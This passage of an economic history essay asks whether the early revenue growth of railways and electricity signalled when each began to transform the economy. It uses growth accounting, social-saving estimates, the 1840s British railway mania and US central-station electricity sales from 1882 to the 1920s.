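# Early revenue growth of past general-purpose technologies as a guide to when they transformed the economy

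## How a technology's sales relate to its effect on the economy

A general-purpose technology is one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. Steam power, electricity and information technology are the standard examples, and economists have argued for others. Firms that sell such a technology often see their revenue climb quickly in its early years, but the effect on the whole economy tends to come later. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) puts the lag at about 80 years for James Watt's steam engine and about 40 years for electricity in the United States.

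Generative AI, software that produces text, images and computer code on request, is now selling fast, and people often start from its revenue when they guess when it will transform the economy. The usefulness of revenue for this purpose depends on what sales figures measure and on the arithmetic that connects them to productivity.

In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) used three tests from earlier work by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg to define a general-purpose technology: it should reach most sectors, get better and cheaper over time, and make it easier to invent new products or processes. They conceded that most technologies pass each test to some degree, so general-purpose technologies differ from others only in how fully they meet the tests.

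Start dates are just as hard to determine. Jovanovic and Rousseau began each era when the technology had reached 1% of use in the median industry, which gives 1894 for electricity and 1971 for information technology. But Thomas Edison's first large power station opened in New York in 1882, and mainframe computers were in use nearly two decades before 1971. Measuring from the later date gives a shorter delay. The first commercial sale is the natural starting point for a question about revenue.

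### Sales, value added and money counted twice

A new industry's revenue ramp is the path of its yearly sales from that first sale onward. Its revenue share is a year's sales divided by the same year's gross domestic product (GDP). Sales include everything the industry sells, but GDP, as defined on the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* page, excludes intermediate goods and services, which producers use up in making other goods and services.

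The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, uses a kayak maker to explain the difference between gross output and value added. The firm's gross output is what it earns from selling kayaks. Its intermediate inputs are the fibreglass, rubber, aluminium and energy that go into them. Its value added is its gross output minus the cost of those inputs. The firm pays this out as wages and taxes or keeps it as profit. The sum of value added across all industries equals GDP.

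Total sales across all industries are much larger than GDP. In the third quarter of 2025, US industries had gross output of $53.5 trillion at an annual rate, while GDP was $31.1 trillion, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate)* (2026). Manufacturers had $7.3 trillion of gross output and $3.0 trillion of value added. Their revenue was therefore equal to about 24% of GDP, but they contributed between 9% and 10% of it.

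Adding up the revenue of a technology's suppliers and of their customers overstates the size of the industry, because it counts the suppliers' sales to those customers twice. In a hypothetical case, a chipmaker that buys nothing from other firms sells $30 of chips to a computer maker, which puts them into a computer and sells it to a household for $100. Total sales are $130, but only the $100 the household paid enters GDP. The other $30 is the chipmaker's revenue, which is already included in the price of the computer.

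If a firm buys a computer to use for several years, national accountants treat the purchase as investment, which is a final use, so GDP includes it. GDP also includes the value the firm later adds with the computer's help. But these two amounts are not separate sums that customers have decided to spend on computing, because the price of the firm's services has to cover the cost of the computer.

### Growth accounting

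Economists usually measure a technology's effect by labour productivity, or output per hour worked. Growth accounting splits labour productivity growth into parts, including capital deepening and growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Capital deepening is the part that comes from giving each worker more or better equipment. TFP growth is the output growth left over after accounting for growth in labour and capital, so it includes the effects of better methods, better organisation and anything else that statisticians have not measured.

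Robert Solow introduced the method in 1957. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, adapted it so that it could isolate a single technology. The two Federal Reserve economists separated computer hardware, software and communication equipment from all other capital, which gives this equation:

*Growth of output per hour = the sum, over each kind of capital, of (its income share × the growth of that capital per hour worked) + (labour's income share × the growth of labour quality) + TFP growth*

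An income share is the fraction of all income that a kind of capital earns. Nobody observes it directly for computers, so Oliner and Sichel inferred it. They assumed that every kind of capital earns the same net return, since firms would otherwise move their money to the better investment. To that return they added the equipment's yearly depreciation and loss of market price. For personal computers in 1997, the net return was about 4%, depreciation 30% and the loss of market price 34%, so a firm had to earn roughly $68 a year from each $100 of machines to make owning them worthwhile. They then multiplied this gross return by the value of the stock and divided by total income to get the income share.

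A technology can grow very fast and still add little to economic growth if its share of income is small. In the first half of the 1990s, the stock of computer hardware in American business grew by about 17% a year, but its income share averaged only 1.4%. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of about a quarter of a percentage point to annual output growth. The contribution to labour productivity growth is a little lower, because that calculation first subtracts the growth of hours worked from the 17%. Fast revenue growth likewise adds little when the revenue is a small share of the economy.

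Revenue enters through the TFP term. Economy-wide TFP growth is itself a sum over industries:

*TFP growth of the economy = the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's revenue share × its own TFP growth)*

Efficiency gains are weighted by sales, even though sales count money twice, because a gain applies to everything an industry produces, including the part made from bought-in materials. Suppose an industry has sales of $100, of which $60 pays for inputs from other firms and $40 is value added. If it makes 10% more from the same labour, capital and materials, the economy has $10 more output, which is 10% of the industry's sales. Value added has then risen by 25%, and applying that to the $40 also gives $10. Applying the 10% to the $40 would wrongly give $4.

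Economists call these sales-based weights Domar weights, and they add up to more than one. Oliner and Sichel used them for semiconductors because most chips end up inside other products. When chipmakers become more efficient, the rest of the economy gets either more chips or the workers and equipment that chipmaking no longer needs, and output rises in both cases.

Suppose a new industry has sales equal to 1% of GDP and its TFP grows by 10% a year, which is very fast. It directly adds 1% × 10%, or about 0.1 percentage points, to the economy's annual productivity growth. In an economy with a GDP of $30 trillion, the industry would sell $300 billion a year, and each year's TFP growth would save about $30 billion of resources. Labour productivity in American business outside farming grew by around 1.5% a year in the early 1990s, so 0.1 points would have been about a fifteenth of that. Economists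 would struggle to distinguish it from the normal fluctuations in the data.

The formula does not include the growth rate of sales. If an industry's revenue doubles from 0.01% to 0.02% of GDP and its TFP growth stays the same, its contribution rises from 0.001 to 0.002 percentage points. Sales growth matters because, if it continues, the industry's revenue share may become large enough for its efficiency gains to have a noticeable effect on the economy. Sales figures also don't measure TFP growth, the other term in the formula. Oliner and Sichel estimated the TFP growth of computer and chip makers mainly from how far the prices of their products fell relative to other prices. This method requires quality-adjusted prices, which track the price of a fixed amount of performance.

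The industry's customers may contribute more to productivity growth than the industry itself does. If the equipment they buy from it generates 1% of national income, and the amount of that equipment per hour worked grows by 20% a year, this capital deepening adds another 0.2 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour.

Economists dispute the assumptions behind these estimates, and different assumptions can change whether computers appear to have raised or reduced growth. Michael Kiley, a colleague of Oliner and Sichel at the Federal Reserve, assumed that installing new computers disrupts a firm's normal work, and concluded that computer hardware had reduced growth since the mid-1970s. Karl Whelan, also at the Federal Reserve, assumed that computers stay fully productive until firms scrap them, and estimated that they added more than 0.8 percentage points a year to growth from 1996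 to 1998. Oliner and Sichel thought Kiley's estimate of the disruption was too large and Whelan's estimate of the stock of computers was somewhat too high.

Growth accounting measures how much computers contributed to growth, not how much slower growth would have been without them. Without computers, firms would have put some of the money they spent on them into other machines, which would also have contributed to growth.

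### The social saving

Economic historians have a second tool, which the American economist Robert Fogel developed to study railways. The social saving is what it would have cost to do the new technology's work with the best older alternative, minus what it did cost. Crafts (2004), in *Social Savings as a Measure of The Contribution of a New Technology*, wrote it as:

*Social saving = (price of the old alternative − price of the new technology) × quantity the new technology supplied*

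Crafts then showed how this connects to revenue. Suppose that wages and other input costs stay constant, and that competition keeps prices in line with costs. A price can then fall only because producers have become more efficient, so the ratio of the old price to the new one equals the ratio of new TFP to old. Dividing the social saving by the industry's revenue leaves the proportional gain in TFP. Hence:

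*Social saving as a share of GDP = the industry's proportional gain in TFP × its revenue share*

Say a canal charges $3 to move a ton between two towns and a railway charges $2, and the railway moves a billion tons in a country with a GDP of $100 billion. The saving is $1 billion, or 1% of GDP. Railway revenue is $2 billion, or 2% of GDP, and the proportional gain in TFP is 3/2 − 1, or 50%. Multiplying the two also gives 1% of GDP. This is the total gain since the railway opened, so comparing it with a yearly growth contribution requires spreading it over the years since then.

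Fogel meant the figure as an upper limit, because it assumes that shippers would have sent just as many tons at $3, when they would have sent fewer. The size of the correction for this depends on the price gap and on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage fall in quantity when the price rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula that Crafts took from Fogel reduces the saving in the invented example by only about a tenth. If the canal had cost nine times as much as the railway, the same elasticity would have halved the estimate.

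The social saving deliberately excludes capital deepening because Fogel wanted to measure what only railways could have added, and the capital invested in them would have earned a normal return elsewhere. Crafts argued that in an economy closed to trade, the social saving roughly equals the industry's own TFP contribution in growth accounting, so each method can be used to check the other.

Trade weakens the link between a technology's sales and its effect on the economy of the country that produces it. British cotton makers exported about half of their output during the industrial revolution while their prices fell steeply, so foreigners received much of the benefit. Crafts cited an estimate by Knick Harley that cotton's growth was worth a little over 11% of British income in 1841. The estimate would have been 25% if it had ignored the falling export price. Similarly, a firm's worldwide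 sales as a share of its home country's GDP are a poor measure of what the technology has done for either the home country or customers abroad.

### What both methods leave out

Neither method counts a technology's spillovers, the gains that users make without paying the seller for them. The usual example is the gain factory owners made by rearranging their buildings after electric motors replaced steam. Growth accounting records such gains as TFP growth in the user's industry, without identifying the technology that led to them. They can be large, and Crafts cited simulations in which the full benefit of a transport improvement was up to 50% greater than the conventional estimate. But the historians who studied steam judged that its spillovers were negligible before 1850, partly because inventors had developed the main advances in textile machinery for other sources of power.

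Both methods also have trouble with new goods, because they treat a new technology as a cheaper way of getting something old. Railway passengers often paid more than they would have for older forms of travel because they wanted the speed. Comparing fares alone would make the railway look like a loss to them.

Those passengers gained consumer surplus, the value buyers get from a product beyond what they pay for it. The social saving includes the surplus from a lower price, but without special adjustment it leaves out the surplus from a new quality such as speed. Ordinary growth accounting leaves that out too, so a technology can benefit its users a good deal and barely affect productivity statistics. The economist Jerry Hausman offered a rough rule for estimating the yearly surplus from a new product: divide half its yearly revenue by the price elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 0.5,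 the surplus equals the revenue. *Quantifying the Contribution of Technological Change to Economic Growth in Different Eras* (Crafts 2003) cites Hausman's estimate that mobile phones gave Americans $111 billion of consumer surplus in 1999, a little over 1% of that year's GDP.

### Two meanings of transformation

People who say that a technology transformed the economy may mean that its effect became visible in productivity data. The relevant measure is then the technology's peak contribution, which is the most it added to annual productivity growth, and the period when this happened. Crafts estimated that steam's peak contribution in Britain, counting both stationary engines and railways, was 0.38 percentage points a year, between 1850 and 1870.

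Identifying when a technology's contribution to economic growth peaked requires an accounting of that technology itself, because national TFP also rises when workers leave farms for factories or when firms grow to a more efficient size. In the historical estimates that Crafts reviewed, technological change accounted for less than 30% of labour productivity growth on average, even on a generous reading.

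Writers on AI timelines often use "transformation" in a strong sense, to mean a change in economic growth on the scale of the industrial revolution. British GDP grew by about 0.6% a year from 1760 to 1780 and by 2.4% a year from 1831 to 1873, a rise of 1.8 percentage points. Steam supplied only a fraction of that rise even at its peak, which is why Crafts rejected the idea that steam was the main source of nineteenth-century British growth.

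Under the revenue-share formula, an industry whose TFP grows by 10% a year would need sales equal to 18% of GDP to add 1.8 points a year through its own TFP alone. That is about three-quarters of the present revenue share of all American manufacturing. Capital deepening and spillovers would lower that requirement, possibly by a lot, but a technology can still satisfy the first of the two meanings and be very far from satisfying the second.

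### Five facts for each technology

Comparing technologies as different as railways and cloud computing requires the same facts about each:

1. The date of the first commercial sale. Patents and demonstrations come earlier and wide adoption comes later, and either would change the measured delay.
2. The early growth rate of sales, with the years it covers. Growth from a tiny base is easy, so a rate without its period means little.
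3. The years in which sales passed 0.1% and 1% of GDP. At the US GDP of late 2025 those marks stand at about $31 billion and $311 billion. With TFP growth of 10% a year, they correspond to direct contributions of 0.01 and 0.1 points.
4. The date and size of the peak contribution, and whether the figure includes capital deepening, TFP or both.
5. What the first customers were buying. Early buyers may want a technology for one narrow job, and their spending then reveals little about its value elsewhere. As late as 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of Britain's steam power, while farms and most services outside transport had hardly touched it.

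## Railway receipts, the 1840s mania and the railways' part in growth

Britain's first major railway, the Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. By the early 1850s companies had laid the main trunk routes, about 7,000 miles, and the network eventually reached about 20,000 miles. The government began to collect figures on the whole industry's receipts only in 1843. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko 2010) lists these receipts alongside modern estimates of GDP, and dividing receipts by GDP gives the railways' revenue share.

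| Year | Miles open | Receipts (£ million) | GDP (£ million) | Revenue share | Receipts per mile (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 2,044 | 4.5 | 459 | 1.0% | 2,202 |
| 1845 | 2,441 | 6.1 | 537 | 1.1% | 2,499 |
| 1848 | 5,345 | 9.8 | 580 | 1.7% | 1,833 |
| 1850 | 6,621 | 12.7 | 534 | 2.4% | 1,918 |
| 1855 | 8,280 | 20.5 | 707 | 2.9% | 2,476 |
| 1860 | 10,433 | 26.4 | 761 | 3.5% | 2,530 |

Railway receipts passed 1% of GDP in about 1844, fourteen years after the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened. Nobody recorded when they passed 0.1%, but a guess based on mileage is about 1833. If each mile earned about £2,200 a year, as in 1843, the 208 miles open in 1833 brought in about £460,000, or 0.11% of GDP. Mileage grew by about 26% a year over the next decade. Receipts grew by 16% a year from 1843 to 1850 and by a little under 8% a year in the 1850s.

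In 1843, passengers paid £3.1 million of the railways' £4.5 million in receipts. Goods receipts overtook passenger receipts in 1852, so anyone who judged the railway by its early customers would have seen it mainly as a faster way for people to travel.

### The mania of the 1840s

Investors in the 1840s had some reason for confidence, because an earlier railway boom had paid off. In the mid-1830s, investors committed more than 8% of a year's GDP to new lines, and overruns then doubled the cost. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, showed that by the mid-1840s they were still earning more than they could get elsewhere. Dividends on 52 established railways rose from 4.3% of paid-in capital in early 1843 to 7.3% in July 1847. Long-term government bonds yielded about 3% at the end of 1844.

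In 1836 the promoters of six railway lines expected them to earn 10.3% on their capital, but in 1843 the lines earned 4.5%. The return fell short mainly because construction cost £11.6 million instead of the expected £5.7 million. The demand forecasts were reasonably good, as revenue reached 80% of the forecast and profit 89%.

Railways carried far more passengers than forecast, but their revenue came out close to the forecasts. Samuel Smiles published a table of 13 railway lines on which the number of passengers in 1846 was 230% of the estimate. But people took much shorter trips than the promoters had expected, 15 miles on average, and often paid less per mile. Public discussion took the more optimistic view that traffic had beaten every forecast, but people used the word "traffic" for both passenger numbers and revenue.

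A railway company needed Parliament's approval to force landowners to sell, so the mileage Parliament authorised is a fair measure of the mania. It approved 91 miles in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Spending lagged behind approval by a year or more and peaked in 1847 at £44 million, or 7.3% of GDP. Nearly all the money came from private individuals.

Promoters forecast revenue by hiring "traffic takers" to estimate how many people and goods already travelled by road along the route. They generally assumed that a railway would carry twice as many passengers as the stagecoaches had. Their forecasts implied that the lines approved from 1844 to 1846, together with those already open, would take in at least £24 million a year by 1850 or 1851. Investors appear to have expected more. Odlyzko reasoned that they hoped for 10% on a total capital of £200 million to £400 million,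 which would have required receipts of £30 million to £60 million a year if running the trains took a third of revenue.

In 1851 it took in £14.4 million. Part of the gap arose because companies had not built all the approved track. Fewer than 7,000 miles were open, while the existing and approved lines would have totalled about 10,000. The new lines also earned 30% to 40% less than their promoters had projected, cost about 50% more to build, and spent about 50% of their revenue on running costs instead of 40%.

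These errors compound. The official projections for the mania lines put the profit at only about 7%. A line planned to cost £100 would need revenue of about £11.70 to earn that £7, if running costs took 40% of revenue. If revenue were 35% lower and running costs took half of it, the profit would be £3.80. If the line also cost £150 to build, the return would be about 2.5%, less than government bonds paid.

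Odlyzko argued that investors could have foreseen this. Tax records gave a good measure of stagecoach travel in England, about 358 million passenger-miles in 1834. Doubling that and charging two pence a mile gives about £6 million a year, and freight in the usual proportion adds about £3 million. By the traffic takers' own method, a national network could therefore earn around £9 million a year. Forecasts of £24 million had probably counted some of the same traffic more than once.

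The argument is good, but the £9 million figure was also wrong. Actual receipts in 1851 were 60% higher, mainly because freight brought in £6.9 million instead of the predicted £3 million. The traffic takers' method allowed for a one-time jump from a new line but otherwise treated the economy as static, when it was growing. A sceptic who did the sums correctly in 1846 would therefore have been right about the shares but would have badly underestimated the industry.

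An index of railway share prices fell 64%, from 167.9 in July 1845 to 60.5 in October 1849. The novelist Charlotte Brontë held shares in the York and North Midland Railway that had originally cost £50, had once reached £120 and were down to £20 by the end of 1849. Owners of ordinary shares bore most of the losses, while people who had lent to the companies, bought preference shares or sold their lines to larger railways almost always did well.

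Economic historians disagree about how foolish the investors were. Odlyzko called the episode a collective hallucination. Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, examined investor records and could classify very few buyers as naive. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, found that share prices predicted short-term changes in dividends well but longer-term changes badly. That fits the timing of the peaks, since dividends on the established lines kept rising until 1847, two years after share prices peaked.

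The payment terms of the shares made things worse. A buyer paid a small deposit and owed the rest in instalments as construction went on. Campbell (2013), in *Deriving the railway mania*, argued that, like borrowing to invest, this arrangement magnified gains and losses, let promoters launch many schemes at once, and pushed prices down when the instalments fell due.

The losses did not stop construction for long. Another boom in the 1860s added about as much track as the one in the 1840s, according to *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022).

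### What railways added to productivity

By 1855 the railways' capital stock was equal to 30% of GDP, by Crafts' figures. He reworked earlier estimates of the railways' costs, receipts and efficiency into growth accounts for three periods:

| | 1830–50 | 1850–70 | 1870–1910 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue share (% of GDP) | 1.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| TFP growth in railways (% a year) | 1.9 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Railway profits (% of GDP) | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
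| Growth of railway capital per worker (% a year) | 22.8 | 5.9 | 0.4 |
| Contribution of TFP (points a year) | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Contribution of capital deepening (points a year) | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Total contribution to labour productivity growth (points a year) | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

The contributions are calculated from the rows above them. In 1850–70, railway receipts averaged 4% of GDP and railway TFP grew by 3.5% a year, so TFP contributed 0.14 percentage points a year (4% × 3.5%). Profits were 2.1% of GDP and capital per worker grew by 5.9% a year, which added 0.12 points. The total of 0.26 points a year was the peak contribution, and it came 20 to 40 years after the first major line opened.

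Crafts' accounts for the whole economy imply that output per worker grew by about 1.15% a year between 1831 and 1873. At their peak, railways therefore supplied a little over a fifth of productivity growth, which is a lot for one industry.

Before 1850 almost all of the railways' contribution to growth was capital deepening. Britain was installing a great deal of new equipment but gaining little extra efficiency from it. Crafts noted that the railways contributed relatively quickly, but not immediately, because the industry was at first small compared with GDP.

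The last column shows why it is hard to infer economic impact from sales. Railway receipts were largest relative to GDP after 1870, when the railways' contribution to growth was smallest. By then, investment had slowed and the companies were improving less quickly. A mature industry can sustain high sales for decades without adding much to growth, because growth depends on year-to-year changes.

The choice of periods affects the estimates somewhat. An earlier version of the accounts, in Crafts's *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (2002), treated 1830 to 1860 as one period and attributed 0.20 percentage points of annual growth to railways, of which 0.05 was TFP.

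### The argument over the social saving

Robert Fogel tested the common belief that railways had been decisive for American growth by estimating their social saving, the extra cost of doing their work by older means. He pointed out that railways would have taken over most of the traffic even if they had been only slightly cheaper than canals, so their wide use proved little about their value.

The estimated saving from railways depends heavily on the alternative they are compared with. If wagons had been the only other way to move goods, the saving from American railways in 1890 would have been more than a third of national income, according to the survey *Social savings* (Leunig, 2010). Compared with canals, the saving on farm products shipped between regions was only about 1%.

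The railways' value was harder to estimate for shipments within regions. Many farms lay far from any waterway and could not have paid for wagons. Without railways they would not have grown grain to ship, so the cost of carting it is not a sensible measure of the railways' value. Fogel therefore worked out which land farmers would have abandoned. He also studied the terrain and designed 37 new canals, totalling 5,000 miles, that he thought would have been worth digging without railways. His total for all freight in 1890, without these adjustments, was 4.7% of national output.

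Albert Fishlow, who had separately estimated a saving of 3.7% for 1859, never accepted Fogel's figure for 1890 and maintained that the true figure was at least 10%. Leunig put the difference at about $0.6 billion and declined to say which man was right, since both were careful and nobody can observe what moving America's freight in 1890 would have cost without railways.

The British estimates are higher for later years. Gary Hawke put the freight saving in England and Wales at 4.1% of national output in 1865, and James Foreman-Peck estimated 10.2% for 1890. By 1890 the railways were more efficient and carried much more.

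Latin American figures are far higher. Crafts collected estimates of 26% for Argentina in 1913 and 31.5% for Mexico in 1910, up from 14.6% in 1895. The usual explanation is that these countries had few canals or navigable rivers, so the railway replaced mules and wagons. Fogel's wagon-only figure for the United States is about as large as the Mexican one, which supports this explanation.

But the explanation does not cover every case. The estimate is 4.8% for Colombia in 1924 and 0.5% for China in 1933. These countries may have built too few lines, run them badly or had less trade to carry. Some estimates are also fragile. One for Spain in 1912 fell from 18.5% to 7% after Alfonso Herranz-Loncán found that road haulage had been cheaper relative to rail than earlier scholars had thought.

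All these freight figures are upper bounds, because they do not correct for price-sensitive demand. Crafts suggested halving them as a rule of thumb. With a price elasticity of 1, Fogel's figure for farm products falls by 28% and Fishlow's for freight by 48%. The correction is much larger for British passengers in 1865. Foreman-Peck took coach travel to have been at least eight times as expensive as rail, and traffic to be even more sensitive to price. On those assumptions, the simple social saving is 4.5 times the passengers' true gain.

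Railways also saved passengers time, and Leunig estimated passengers' savings in Britain for every year from 1843 to 1912. Time saved during paid working hours can raise GDP, but national accounts do not include time saved on commuting or leisure trips. For the United States in 1890, an estimate that includes passengers' time put their gain at 2.6% of national output, on top of the saving on freight.

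Paul David objected that the method left out economies of scale. Cheap transport lets a factory sell to a whole country, and if its unit costs fall as it grows, its customers benefit from cheaper production as well as cheaper transport. David suggested that the full benefit could be ten times the social saving. His claim is weaker because he named no industries where this had happened, but examples are easy to find. The mail-order firm Sears had a 786-page catalogue by 1897 and could hardly have run that business using canals instead of railways.

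Firms can also become more productive by locating near one another, which cheap transport makes easier. Crafts and Abay Mulatu found that this effect was small in Britain in 1911, because canals had already allowed industry to cluster.

### Market access

Later researchers tried to capture these wider effects by comparing local areas. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (2016), Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of American counties by rail, water and wagon. They used these routes to calculate each county's market access, which is roughly the number of people it could trade with, with less weight on those who were costly to reach. A new line hundreds of miles away can raise a county's market access, so the measure picks up effects that comparing counties with and without a railway would miss.

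They found that farmland rose in value where market access improved between 1870 and 1890. From this relationship, they estimated that American farmland in 1890 would have been worth 60% less without railways. The yearly loss equals about 3.2% of national output, moderately more than Fogel's comparable figure. Fogel's hypothetical canals would have offset only about 13% of the loss.

A very different method produced a similar answer for agriculture. Its own weakness is that removing the entire network is a far larger change than any the counties experienced in those twenty years. The estimate also leaves out any effect the railways had on manufacturing.

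In *Growth Off the Rails* (2024), Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg used county records from the census of manufactures to estimate that American productivity in 1890 would have been roughly a quarter lower without railways. This figure is much larger because they did not share Fogel's assumption that every firm already used labour, materials and equipment up to the point where the last dollar spent on them yielded a dollar of output. Under that assumption, expanding production brings no gain beyond the saving on transport. Hornbeck and Rotemberg found that many manufacturers were well short of that point. When railways led these firms to expand, each extra dollar of inputs yielded more than a dollar of output, and the country gained the difference.

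Their result depends on how well census records measure the gap between the value of output and its cost. Some of that gap may be expenses that the census missed, in which case the gain would be smaller. The American figure also does not apply to Britain, where distances were short and coastal ships and canals already connected the main industrial towns. The question remains unsettled after sixty years of work on one of the best-documented technologies in history, with estimates as far apart as 5% and 25%.

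### Why users gained more than owners

Hawke's estimates imply that British railway investment earned a social return of about 15% a year. For every £100 invested, shareholders and lenders received about £5 a year and railway users gained about £10.

Crafts attributed this largely to competition. Rival companies served all the major intercity routes, and coastal ships competed with the railways for freight. Ships still carried almost 60% of domestic freight ton-miles in 1910. Railways therefore had to pass on most of their efficiency gains through lower charges. The manias also helped users, because investors paid for lines they would not have built had they known the returns, and the track remained after share prices collapsed.

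Receipts measure what users pay, so a fall in charges can reduce them just when users gain most. In a competitive industry, revenue and profit can both be disappointing even while the technology brings large benefits.

### What receipts showed in 1850

An observer in 1850 could have divided the government's tally of railway receipts by rough estimates of national income, around £500 million, to get a revenue share of about 2.5%. This was enough to conclude that railways were no longer a minor industry but were still too small to have transformed the economy. Hawke's later estimate of the social saving for 1850 supports this conclusion. It was £9.7 million, or 1.9% of GDP, which is less than the British economy normally grew in a year at the time.

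If receipts had kept growing by 16% a year, they would have reached £56 million in 1860, more than twice the actual figure. But other evidence was discouraging, as receipts per mile had fallen by almost a quarter since 1845 and shares were near their lowest point. In 1855, *The Economist* was still describing the railways as commercial failures, though this was the middle of the two decades when they contributed most to British productivity.

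Even a perfect forecast of railway receipts would not have been enough to predict the railways' contribution to growth. An observer in 1850 who knew that receipts would average 4% of GDP over the next twenty years, and who assumed that railway TFP would keep growing by 1.9% a year, would have predicted a TFP contribution of 0.08 percentage points a year. The actual contribution was 0.14 points, because railway TFP began to grow almost twice as fast. The observer could not have predicted that change from the receipts of 1850.

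## Electricity sales from 1882 and the factory productivity surge of the 1920s

In September 1882 Thomas Edison's company began supplying electric current for lamps from its Pearl Street station in lower Manhattan. Electricity raised American productivity most in the 1920s, after factory owners had put motors on their machines and rearranged their buildings to suit. The early industry's revenue came mainly from lighting, so it reflected demand for lamps rather than for factory motors.

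### Revenue from Pearl Street to 1929

For the first twenty years, no one collected reliable national figures on the revenue of central stations, which are power stations that sell current to others. Census Bureau officials judged the few numbers from 1890 too fragmentary to compare with later ones (*Central Electric Light and Power Stations 1907*, 1910). The first complete census covered the year to June 1902, and the next covered 1907.

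*Private Electric Light and Power Companies* (King, 1922) uses census returns to estimate private stations' income for 1907 and 1912, excluding investment income. Monthly totals for the end of the 1920s come from *Electrical Energy Distributed, Gross Revenue from Central Revenue Sales for United States* in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service. The table divides these figures by gross national product, which was within about 1% of GDP in this period.

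| Year | All stations ($ million) | Private stations ($ million) | National product ($ billion) | Revenue share, all | Revenue share, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1902 | 85.7 | 78.7 | 21.6 | 0.40% | 0.36% |
| 1907 | 175.6 | 159.7 | 30.4 | 0.58% | 0.53% |
| 1912 | – | 274.0 | 39.4 | – | 0.70% |
| 1928 | 1,918 | – | 97.0 | 2.0% | – |
| 1929 | 2,106 | – | 103.1 | 2.0% | – |

Revenue of all stations grew by about 14% a year between the 1902 and 1907 censuses, which were five and a half years apart. Revenue of privately owned stations grew by 11% a year from 1907 to 1912. Municipal stations took about 8% of the industry's income in both 1902 and 1907. If they had the same share in 1912, all stations together earned about $298 million that year, and their revenue grew by about 12% a year from 1912 to 1929.

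Electricity revenue passed 0.1% of national product in about 1890, though that date is a guess. That share was about $12 million in the late 1880s. If sales had grown by 14% a year before 1902, as they did just after, they would have reached that amount in about 1887. Young industries usually grow faster than that, which would make the true date later. If sales grew steadily between 1912 and 1929, they would have reached 1% of national product in about 1921, when a recession cut national product by nearly a quarter. That was 39 years after Pearl Street opened, whereas British railways took only fourteen years to reach the same share.

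Because prices fell, revenue grew more slowly than the amount of electricity sold. Stations took in 3.42 cents for each kilowatt-hour they generated in 1902 and 3.00 cents in 1907. By 1912 they took in 2.62 cents, according to *Water Power Cuts Cost*, a newspaper report on that year's census.

The gap widened during the First World War. Private companies more than doubled their output, from 11.0 billion kilowatt-hours in 1912 to 24.4 billion in 1917. King estimated that their value added rose from $154 million to $234 million over the same period, but was 0.39% of national product in both years. Electricity rates had not kept up with wartime inflation.

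### Power that never appeared in these sales

Many factories, hotels and department stores made their own electricity. The Census Bureau estimated that there were 50,000 of these private plants in 1902, compared with 3,620 central stations, and perhaps 65,000 in 1907. Central-station revenue excludes what the owners of private plants spent on engines, generators and coal.

This omission matters most for factories. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, found that electric motors made up just under 25% of the capacity that drove factory machinery in 1909, and that 64% of this motor capacity ran on electricity the factories generated themselves, so power companies supplied only about 9% of the total. By 1919 motors made up 53% of the capacity and 57% of motor capacity ran on purchased electricity, which raised the power companies' share to about 30%. Revenue from electricity sales therefore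 missed much of the early shift to electric motors.

The series also omits street railways, which generated 47% of the current that the census counted in 1902. They used most of it for their own trams, and their passengers paid for it in fares. They sold some to outsiders, for $7.7 million in 1902 and $20.1 million in 1907, and adding those sales would raise the 1907 total by 11%. The series also leaves out sales by the makers of lamps, motors and generators, though adding these in full would count some money twice.

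However, the income recorded for 1907 slightly overstates actual revenue, because about $6 million of it was the estimated value of electricity that nobody paid for, which municipal stations supplied to their own towns or private companies gave away.

### What the first customers bought

The census broke down income by use, and Hopkins and Bond, in *Scientific American Reference Book*, reprinted the results for 1902. Stations earned $84.2 million from electric service that year, of which $70.1 million, or 83%, came from lighting:

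| Use in 1902 | Income ($ million) | Share of electric earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lamps, private customers | 41.9 | 50% |
| Arc lamps, streets and public places | 17.0 | 20% |
| Arc lamps, private customers | 8.5 | 10% |
| Incandescent lamps, streets and public places | 2.7 | 3% |
| Stationary motors | 9.9 | 12% |
| Everything else | 4.1 | 5% |

Arc lamps were very bright and suited streets and large halls. Few of the private customers were households. *The Dynamo & the Computer* (David, 1990) noted that only 3% of American homes had electric light in 1899, so shops, offices and hotels presumably bought most of the rest. "Everything else" included $30,000 for charging electric cars.

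In 1902, central stations powered 101,064 stationary motors with a combined capacity of about 625,000 horsepower. That was about 6% of the 9.9 million horsepower American factories had used to drive their machines in 1899. Some of the motors ran lifts or other equipment rather than factory machines, so central stations' share of factory power would have been smaller.

Demand for power was growing faster than demand for light. Between the two censuses, income from motors rose by 21% a year and income from lighting by 11%. By 1907, lighting's share of electric earnings had fallen to 74% and the motors' share had risen to 17%. Motor income would have been a better guide to where electricity was heading than total income. The 74 largest stations earned 62% of all motor income, while the 3,038 smallest earned 1.4%.

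Lighting did help bring electric motors into factories. Stations built for evening lighting had idle capacity during the day, and Edison's company encouraged customers to buy motors because powering them then cost it little extra. Revenue from lamps paid for much of the network that factories later used. But that revenue was no guide to how much a factory would gain from motors, or when.

### From line shafts to one motor per machine

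In a typical factory of the 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel powered all the machines. It turned an iron or steel shaft, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Leather belts connected this line shaft to shorter shafts, and more belts connected those to the machines. Belts also carried power upstairs through holes in the floors.

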